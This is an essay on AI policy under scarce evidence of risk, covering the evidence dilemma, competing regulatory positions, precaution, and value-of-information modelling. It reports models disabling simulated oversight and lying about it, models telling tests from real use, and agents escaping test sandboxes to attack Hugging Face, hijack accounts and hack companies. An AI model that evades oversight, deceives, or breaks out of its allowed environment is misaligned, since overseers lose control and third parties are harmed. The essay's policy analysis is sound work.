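# Making AI policy when there is almost no evidence about the risks

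## What is known about advanced AI risks, and what policymakers can do without knowing more

General-purpose AI systems are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or making images. Some, called agents, also browse websites, run code and send messages with little human oversight. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to UN News (2026).

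Governments have to decide what, if anything, to require of companies that develop advanced AI. With older technologies, they could often wait and measure the damage before writing rules. Data on the damage from advanced AI are poor where they exist, and there are none yet on the outcomes people fear most.

### The evidence dilemma

After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, the governments present set up a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contribute, and the assessment makes no policy recommendations. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities change fast but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive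 data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, in January 2025, used the same term and warned that waiting might make some risks impossible to reduce. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, says more bluntly that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has gone.

Rapid progress in AI makes the lack of evidence worse. The UN panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If so, a study that finished a year ago tested systems whose hardest tasks were about a third to an eighth as complex as today's. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl began publishing updates between editions of their annual report, as described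 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

The problem is much older than AI. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), thinking mainly of nuclear power and industrial pollution. In his best-known sentence, he wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), and that once the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. A young technology is still changing, but its effects show only when people use it at scale. By then firms, workers and customers have adapted to it and will fight changes to it.

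Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that most people who cite him ignore them. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate mistakes, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. Policymakers can follow this advice without predicting the harm, as long as they expect to be wrong.

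The dilemma is not absolute either. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well since Collingridge wrote. A new factory may be unfamiliar, but the chemistry of its smoke is well understood. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse, but a limited number of competent organisations run them, with several layers of protection, and carefully record the small failures that kill nobody. Control has gone worst where a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, or where the danger depends on how people respond to it. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions well.

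### The state of the evidence in late 2026

The evidence on AI risks varies widely from one risk to another. Since January 2025, it has grown a great deal for hacking and for agents that act against instructions, moderately for biological misuse and jobs, and very little for how often fraud and sexual abuse occur. Because of this variation, it would be inaccurate to call the evidence as a whole nearly empty. It would also be inaccurate to say of all these risks that "we can no longer say we did not know," as UN News reported UN Secretary-General António Guterres saying when the UN panel published its findings.

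Criminals are known to use cloned voices and faces for fraud. Executives have authorised transfers of millions to impostors, and ordinary people have sent smaller sums to callers posing as relatives. People also make intimate deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, mostly of women and girls. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them. They also cite a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Nobody has a reliable rate for either harm. Monthly totals in incident databases have climbed since 2021, but this may reflect more crime, more reporting or more people using AI. Analysts can't calculate a rate from these totals without knowing how much people use AI, and the totals also miss victims who are too embarrassed to come forward.

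The evidence has changed fastest on hacking. For the 2026 edition, which covers research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no report of an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. The nearest thing was a campaign the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against 30 organisations and broken into a handful, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work unaided, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Within eight months of the cut-off, AI agents had attacked a real company without anyone directing them to. It is still hard to say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, or how much it adds to the total number of attacks, since better detection also raises the number recorded.

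The evidence on biological weapons is real but indirect. One study found that a 2025 model, OpenAI's o3, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That result measures knowledge, but policymakers want to know the marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what a person could already do with existing tools. Researchers try to measure this with "uplift studies", in which some participants use an AI system and others only the internet to attempt a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one. Early studies found small effects or none, but their samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. A later one, from Anthropic, found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Bengio and colleagues want larger studies before drawing a firm conclusion, which seems right, because a novice with a written plan would still have to obtain the materials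 and do the laboratory work. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help a novice, but outsiders can infer little about the size of the risk from that precaution.

There are better statistics on job losses, but no agreement on how to interpret them. General-purpose AI can automate or assist with tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. New research from the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. Several other studies found that, since late 2022, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen among early-career workers but held steady or risen among older ones. These findings are compatible, and economists disagree mainly about the future, particularly whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people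 can. Employment figures from the past three years cannot settle that question.

That leaves catastrophic loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. Most of their evidence came from laboratories, where models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

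In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Observers call this the first real case of a loss-of-control scenario, though the immediate consequences were limited, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). On 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the attack, the company had described pausing another unreleased model that had escaped its sealed-off computing environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Agents from Anthropic had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and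 hacked into companies, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks noted in *AISN #79* (2026).

These incidents do not count under the February definition, because people regained control. "Near misses" is a better name for them. There have still been no catastrophes, so nobody can calculate how often they occur, and "nearly empty" remains a fair description for that one question. But there are now some near misses, and there were none when the first edition came out. People can learn from near misses, as they did in aviation, if someone collects them.

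### Three reasons why evidence is missing

Reporting laws cannot produce statistics on AI catastrophes before one has happened. Governments can pay for experiments and for careful models of how a disaster might unfold, and they can investigate near misses, but they will have to base their decisions on indirect evidence. AI models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean test result may prove less than it seems to.

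In other cases, the evidence is missing because nobody has collected it, even though the harm is already occurring or the experiment is feasible. Bengio and colleagues find little agreement among experts on how common AI-enabled extortion is, or how much AI-made child sexual abuse material circulates in schools. One of the studies they cite on intimate imagery in schools was based on 17 American educators. Evaluators have also paid less attention to chemical weapons than to biological ones. Filling these gaps would mostly take money and persistence, including population surveys, better crime statistics, and funding for large trials that companies have little reason to run.

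The remaining evidence exists, but the people who have it have not shared it. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they often have stronger systems in-house than any outsider can examine. Some of their reasons for withholding this information are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets or security. Governments withhold information too. Hiscott and colleagues reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but declined to publish it. More research funding does little to close this kind of gap, which requires a legal duty to disclose, protection for employees who speak up, or access for outside inspectors. Scientists from around the world call for something similar in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which urges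 policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

When a company doesn't report an incident, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether it failed to notice or kept quiet. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack in July, but the public did not learn until September that its agents had been hijacking user accounts there and probing the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). A company that fails to notice such activity needs better monitoring, while one that notices and keeps quiet needs a reporting deadline.

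All three causes limit the evidence on biological misuse. There is no known AI-enabled attack to study. The most informative experiments might breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless substitutes instead. Developers publish their evaluations in varying detail or withhold them as too sensitive. A reporting law would help only with this last problem.

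### Five options, and a test for them

People disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates at all. Whatever the answer, a government that lacks evidence has more choices than doing nothing or passing a permanent law. Five of them have a track record in other fields:

- A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, such as a class of experiment or the training of larger models. It gives researchers time to study the danger, and it is a different thing from a "moratorium on rules", which halts lawmakers and leaves developers free to carry on.
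- A pilot is a limited real use of a technology, run to learn from it before wider use. A regulatory sandbox is a related scheme in which chosen firms test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.
- Required reporting obliges companies to hand over information they hold, such as test results, safety plans or records of accidents. It is the plainest example of an evidence-seeking policy, meaning a rule whose first purpose is to produce information for later decisions.
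- A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Much then depends on the default at expiry, which is whatever the law will be if nobody acts in time.
- Adaptive regulation means rules that lawmakers write with a planned procedure for revising them as evidence arrives. The procedure may fix dates for review, or name in advance the findings that would trigger a change.

Sunset clauses and adaptive regulation apply Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions to the law itself. The other three options act on the technology or on the companies. All five are supposed to help policymakers learn something, so it is fair to judge each by whether it produced usable evidence, whether the evidence came in time, and whether policymakers used it in a later decision.

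The word "usable" excludes a lot of evidence. Incident reports without a denominator don't give a rate, and a regulator can do little with a safety plan that only its writers can interpret. "In time" means before the decision, or before a deadline passed and the default took effect. Use is the hardest to establish because officials do not always record what changed their minds, but someone should at least have kept, changed or dropped a rule with the evidence in hand. A measure can produce usable evidence in time and still fail this test.

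The test doesn't measure whether a policy protects people, so governments have to weigh that separately. A halt from which nobody learns anything may still have been right if it kept people from harm in the meantime, and a pilot may have hurt its participants even if governments learned a lot from it.

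## Deciding whether to act before the evidence arrives

Much of the argument about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI began with a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to safeguard against catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. Some people held that costly rules need strong evidence first. Others replied that missing evidence is itself a reason to regulate, as long as the rules produce information. A third position, which is older and comes from environmental law, is that governments should restrict an activity even on little evidence if the harm might be irreversible. The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because the people who hold them are often thinking of different rules.

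### Strong evidence before costly rules

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published the best-known statement of the first position, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They still wanted governments to act in the meantime, and asked for more research on risks, more openness from developers, an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real misuse, and a "blueprint" that matches possible findings to policy responses. They did not say which policies count as highly committal, and much of the later disagreement is about which ones do.

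The argument that governments should learn more before they restrict anything is roughly as follows. Restricting AI does fairly certain harm, since people lose the use of a product or the freedom to publish one. The harm that a restriction would prevent is conjectural, and nobody can put a defensible probability on it. A government ought to be able to justify a restriction to the people it burdens. A rule aimed at a poorly understood risk may also miss the risk or make it worse.

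Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles human extinction caused by AI. Another is to use a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts let them estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and politics. The third is personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, was 0.38%.

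Track records can't show which forecaster is right about rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore have an excellent record.

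A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, its authors can't be confident that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" it, as they also claim. They answer that the burden of proof is on people who want the state to limit freedom, so only those people have to justify their numbers. That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts, and people exposed to a new hazard haven't agreed to it either. It is easier to accept the essay's practical advice that governments should prefer policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. The same reader added, fairly, that these policies should also help if the risk is high.

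Casado (2024), a venture capitalist, takes the strictest position on waiting for evidence. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, he proposes keeping to existing law until people understand the marginal risk of AI. He cites two false alarms, that OpenAI's GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release, as many people said, and that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, and he told a conference that because of this bias he should have a voice in the debate but should not drive it (Fortune, 2024). His description of the risks as mostly hypothetical is now out of date for hacking and for agents that act against instructions.

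Marginal risk is a useful idea, but people use the term differently. Bommasani and colleagues use it in its usual sense, to mean the risk that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Casado uses it to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If cloned voices doubled telephone fraud, the increase would be a large marginal risk by the first definition but might not count by the second, since fraud is an old crime and already illegal. The baseline also matters, because if evaluators compare each new model with last year's models, several small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. A policymaker who asks for evidence of marginal risk should specify which tools to compare AI with, and from what year.

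The governor's own position is harder to classify. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it would cover trivial uses of a large model and miss a dangerous small one, while giving the public a false sense of security. He also wanted any solution to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in evidence. Newsom didn't define his phrase, but analyzing a trajectory involves projecting it forward, so he can't have meant that the harm must already have happened.

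The expert report he commissioned after the veto supports that reading. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past technologies as evidence, alongside observed harms. This broader definition weakens the case for waiting, because governments can have the first four kinds of evidence before anyone is hurt.

### Missing evidence as a reason to regulate

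*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, February 2025) is the main reply to the evidence-first position. It accepts that evidence is indispensable, but argues that requiring too much of it before acting makes evidence harder to get. Its case depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they work, for example through duties to test, document and report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper argues that ignorance about a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule.

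Their first premise is that the existing evidence is biased, so waiting for more of it won't correct the bias. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. It is fairly simple to train a model not to insult a demographic group, but much harder to find the subtler associations that remain. Some harms also have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record made engineers less attentive to warnings.

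The people who produce the evidence may also have blind spots. AI researchers come mostly from a few countries and may overlook, for instance, how a model treats caste in India. Many also have ties to the industry. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. It also cites an analysis of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any potential for harm.

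Narayanan and Kapoor complain of bias in the opposite direction, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both complaints can be correct, since one concerns measurements of present systems and the other guesses about future ones. Both are also reasons not to wait passively, because company disclosures and expert surveys will not become more representative on their own.

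Casper and colleagues also draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three statements with the subject blacked out and invite readers to guess the source. One comes from a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third comes from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The three statements are strikingly similar. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

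But an argument isn't false just because tobacco companies once used it. When the doctor testified, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Oil companies had internal forecasts of severe climate damage while they disputed the subject in public. In those cases the evidence existed, and interested people hid or denied it. For the gravest AI risks, much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Hiscott notes another difference in that some leaders of AI companies talk about the dangers constantly, though perhaps to influence how governments oversee them. The precedents therefore support making companies disclose what they know, but offer less support for restricting what companies may build.

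Disclosure is also most of what Casper and colleagues want. They propose 15 objectives, nearly all of which would produce records that somebody outside the company can examine:

| Kind | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that researches risks, evaluates systems and collects good practice |
| Documentation by developers | Registration of frontier models; intended behaviour and basic facts such as scale; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring reports after release; security measures; computing resources; shutdown procedures |
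| Accountability | Access to these documents for the authorities in full and for the public in redacted form; power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers |
| Other practices | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

One reason to require companies to write down what they already know is that they have a legal incentive not to. A published guide for American businesses warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. Where documentation is voluntary, a careful company can end up worse off in court than one that avoided looking for problems. Requiring every developer to keep records removes the advantage of not looking, and if courts can compare those records, the company with the least thorough ones looks the worst.

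Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that these duties are too burdensome. They argue that paperwork burdens developers much less than a ban would, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most demanding duties. That answer is fair for those three companies but less reassuring for a small developer, which is one reason to confine the duties to frontier models.

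Critics also complain that reports will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that any restrictions would follow because the information persuaded policymakers, and that people who asked for evidence-based policy shouldn't object to that. This reply is less convincing against the worry that an agency with a staff and a budget will look for more to regulate, whatever the reports contain.

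The line between the two kinds of rule is also less clear than the food example suggests. A duty to test a model becomes a substantive rule if the model can't be released after a bad result. SB 1047 contained both kinds. It would have made developers write and follow safety plans without dictating what the plans should contain, as Transformer explained after the veto. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Readers who mainly noticed the prohibition could therefore think the bill obviously needed strong evidence, while those who mainly noticed the plans could find that demand absurd.

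### How far the two positions have converged

In July 2025 all seventeen signatories of the 2024 proposal and three others published a second statement that came close to the evidence-seeking position. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent action. In 2024 they had wanted further study of what developers should report and to whom, but they now recommended that policymakers require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments. They also wanted monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for independent researchers, whose tests often violate the companies' terms of service. The second statement disclosed some signatories' industry posts that the first had left out, an omission Casper and colleagues had sharply criticised.

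The signatories and Casper and colleagues still disagree on some process rules. The signatories would "incentivize" testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would require it and add an independent assessor. The signatories are wary of using cost or computing power alone to decide which companies to cover. Casper and colleagues accept such thresholds for process rules, because the worst likely mistake is that a few companies do unnecessary paperwork. They would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before using the same threshold to ban anything.

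Narayanan, one of the signatories, has moved in the same direction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which he wrote with Kapoor, recommends "evidence-seeking policies" and suggests judging every AI policy partly by its effect on the evidence. At least among academics, the serious dispute over process rules is now mostly about details. The agreement doesn't include everyone who asks for evidence first, since Casado wanted no departure from existing law.

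The gap on substantive rules is nearly as wide as before. The July 2025 statement largely left it to future work to decide which evidence should trigger which restriction. If-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated finding occurs, could help narrow this gap. Transformer recommended them in 2024 because people who disagree about whether a dangerous capability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. They still have to agree on a test that would detect the capability.

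### Precaution against irreversible harm

Neither position deals well with a harm that would arrive before the evidence and could not be undone. Environmental lawyers developed the precautionary principle for this case, and it has weaker and stronger versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a meeting of scientists, officials and activists, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, the Rio version would only rule out using a lack of full certainty as an excuse for delay, while the Wingspread version would require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, and perhaps before they train it.

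In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the classic objection that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids them all. A halt on AI might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a medicine, or a tool that would have found a security flaw in a hospital's software before criminals did. In his view, people find the principle helpful only because they consider some of the risks and overlook others. They feel losses more than forgone gains, believe that nature is benign, and concentrate on dangers that come easily to mind.

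This objection succeeds against anyone who applies the strong principle mechanically, but it doesn't show that the risks on each side are equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that society could avoid many offshore oil wells by saving energy, which carries no appreciable risk of catastrophe. AI policy has similar options. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing the software of hospitals and power grids would reduce the danger from AI, and would be worth doing even if AI turned out to be harmless.

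In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed two narrower versions of the precautionary principle. Under the first, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, as an investor pays for an option. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst cases, because people tend to underrate catastrophic losses.

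Whether a decision can be undone is a better guide to acting early than danger alone, because policymakers can often tell this in advance. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall the copies. Government policies also vary in how easily they can be undone. A reporting duty is easy to repeal, but a licensing system is much harder to remove once an industry has organised itself around it, so the evidence dilemma also includes the risk of acting too early.

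Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critics of precaution, try to say when it is justified in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They hold that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite the US government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which would have hindered online banking and shopping. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled those restrictions back. They also doubt that restrictions on access to AI models would last, since openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

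The May 2026 essay's tests are sensible, and under them precautions against loss of control inside AI companies need less justification than limits on what the public may use. When a criminal misuses a model, the developer is at most indirectly responsible, so restricting the developer burdens the wrong party. The developer is directly responsible when its own agents break out of a test and attack another company, and this harm is no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI's agents did it in July 2026.

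### What it is worth to wait and learn

Economists can compare acting now with learning first by estimating the value of information, which is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, because someone learned something beforehand. Information that couldn't change the decision has no value in this sense.

Information matters more when a choice can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, considered a natural area that people could either develop or preserve. If they develop it now, they can't reverse that when they later learn what the area was worth, but if they preserve it, they can still choose either. The extra value of keeping the choice open until the information comes is called quasi-option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar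 result the same year, showing that people who treat the average outcome as certain make irreversible choices too readily.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 to society if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is hazardous, in which case it brings no benefit and causes an irreversible loss of 500. The government can allow the technology now or halt it for one period, which reduces the benefit by 10 if the technology is safe. During the halt, it can pay 5 for a study. It could also pay 5 for a pilot, which delays full use for just as long.

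| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Ban it for good | | 0 |
| Allow it now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Halt without a study, then allow it | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 | 31 |
| Halt with a perfect study | 0.9 × 90 − 5 | 76 |
| Halt with a study that catches a share q of hazards | 0.9 × 90 − 5 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 500 | 26 + 50q |
| Pilot that risks 1% of the loss | 0.9 × 90 − 5 − 0.1 × 5 | 75.5 |
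| Pilot that risks the whole loss | 0.9 × 90 − 5 − 0.1 × 500 | 26 |

If the government had to choose today between allowing the technology and banning it for good, it should allow it. Pausing the technology without studying it is worse than allowing it now, because the government would face the same odds after the pause and would have lost some of the benefit. Pausing it for a perfect study is worth almost twice as much as allowing it now, because the government would then allow it only if it is safe.

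The halt can be worthwhile even if the study misses most hazards. Perfect information would be worth 50, because it would avoid an expected loss of 0.1 × 500. This is also the quasi-option value of the halt, which a government gives up if it allows the technology at once. The delay costs 9 on average and the study costs 5, for a total of 14. The halt is therefore better than allowing the technology now if q, the share of hazards the study catches, is more than 14/50, or 0.28.

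False alarms raise that threshold. If the study also wrongly flags a share f of safe technologies as hazardous, the value falls by 81f. A study that detects 80% of hazards is worth 66 if it produces no false alarms, but only 39 if it wrongly flags a third of safe technologies, which is slightly worse than not halting.

Although the two pilots produce the same information at the same price, one is worth almost three times as much as the other because a small use of its technology can do only a small amount of damage. A trial of an AI system that gives tax advice, for example, can harm only the people who take part. With an engineered virus, or an agent that can copy itself to other computers, one failure might cause the entire loss, and a pilot would then be worth less than allowing the technology without any trial. Policymakers need another way to study that kind of harm, and there may not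 be one.

The example assumes a 10% chance of hazard, which is the figure people dispute most. With everything else unchanged, a halt with a perfect study is better than allowing the technology whenever that chance is above about 2.9%, which is almost exactly the median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, allowing the technology at once would be better. But extinction would be much worse than the example's loss of five times the benefit, and if the loss is 5,000, even a 0.38% chance would justify the halt. A large enough loss would justify a halt however small the probability, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. It is safer to use the calculation to find the probability at which the decision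 would change, and then ask whether anyone can show that the true figure is above or below it.

A foreign competitor may release the same technology during the halt. If it does, and the technology is hazardous, assume everyone suffers the full loss. The country that halted would then have lost time and spent money on the study and still be exposed. If such a release is certain, the value of a halt with a perfect study falls from 76 to 26. That halt is better than allowing the technology only if the chance of a release is below 72%. With a study that catches half of all hazards, the limit drops to 44%, assuming that a rival's release cancels whatever the study would have saved.

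Delay can also do harm. In the example, it destroys a tenth of the benefit, which might be a reasonable figure for a slightly better chatbot. But if the technology would cure a disease, people would die during the halt who would otherwise have lived. A perfect study would be worth waiting for until the delay destroyed half of the benefit, but a study that detects half of the hazards would be worth it only until the delay destroyed a little over a fifth.

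The example also assumes that the government has people who can commission the study, understand it and act on the result. *Radical Optionality*, which the research organisation LawAI also published, makes building that ability the first priority. It argues that because nobody knows what transformative AI will be able to do, governments should be able to respond to many different outcomes before they commit to one. A government without that ability might order the halt, pay for the study and then make the decision it would have made without the study. In the example, that would be worth 26, or 14 less than never halting.

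## Stating what evidence is needed and whether it can be had

A study is worth paying for only if some result would change a decision. Officials therefore need to ask narrower questions than "Is advanced AI dangerous?" No study could answer that, and a minister who was told "yes" still wouldn't know what to do. Before officials commission a study, they should be able to name the decision that depends on it, the result that would change that decision, who can do the measurement, when they need the answer and who will pay.

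### From a worry to a question

Take the fear that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons. One decision that depends on it is whether developers may publish the weights of models that have no biological safeguards. Publication is irreversible, so it is worth having the evidence first. A government might write its request like this:

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether developers may publish the weights of new models without biological safeguards |
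| Result that would change it | Novices with the model complete a harmless substitute task at least twice as often as novices with only the internet |
| Who measures | A laboratory independent of the developer, using the model with its safeguards off |
| By when | Before the developer publishes the weights |
| Who pays | The government, or all developers through a levy, so that no developer chooses the researchers |
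| If the result is unclear | Publication waits for a larger study |

Officials will be tempted to leave out the last row, which covers what happens if the result is inconclusive. Studies of rare or hard-to-measure things often end that way, and unless people have agreed beforehand what to do, both sides will say the result supports them. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a similar argument, and an if-then commitment can't work without it.

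People also have to be able to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development, which could greatly speed up AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had seen extensive private data, but both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence.

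Asking the wrong question can be as bad as setting a vague threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research, relying partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had addressed full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

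Who should measure the risks and who should pay for it are also unsettled. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it worked under an unpaid agreement, relied mainly on information from Anthropic and had ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared much more but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave policymakers with a conclusion they can't check. A government that paid for the assessment and had a legal right to see the evidence would be in a better position to check it.

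### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came close to answering a question like the one in the table. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks that together were a harmless model of how a scientist would make a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

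Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. A government whose threshold was a doubling could not have determined whether AI reached it, but one whose threshold was a tripling could have concluded that AI did not, at least for the models of mid-2025.

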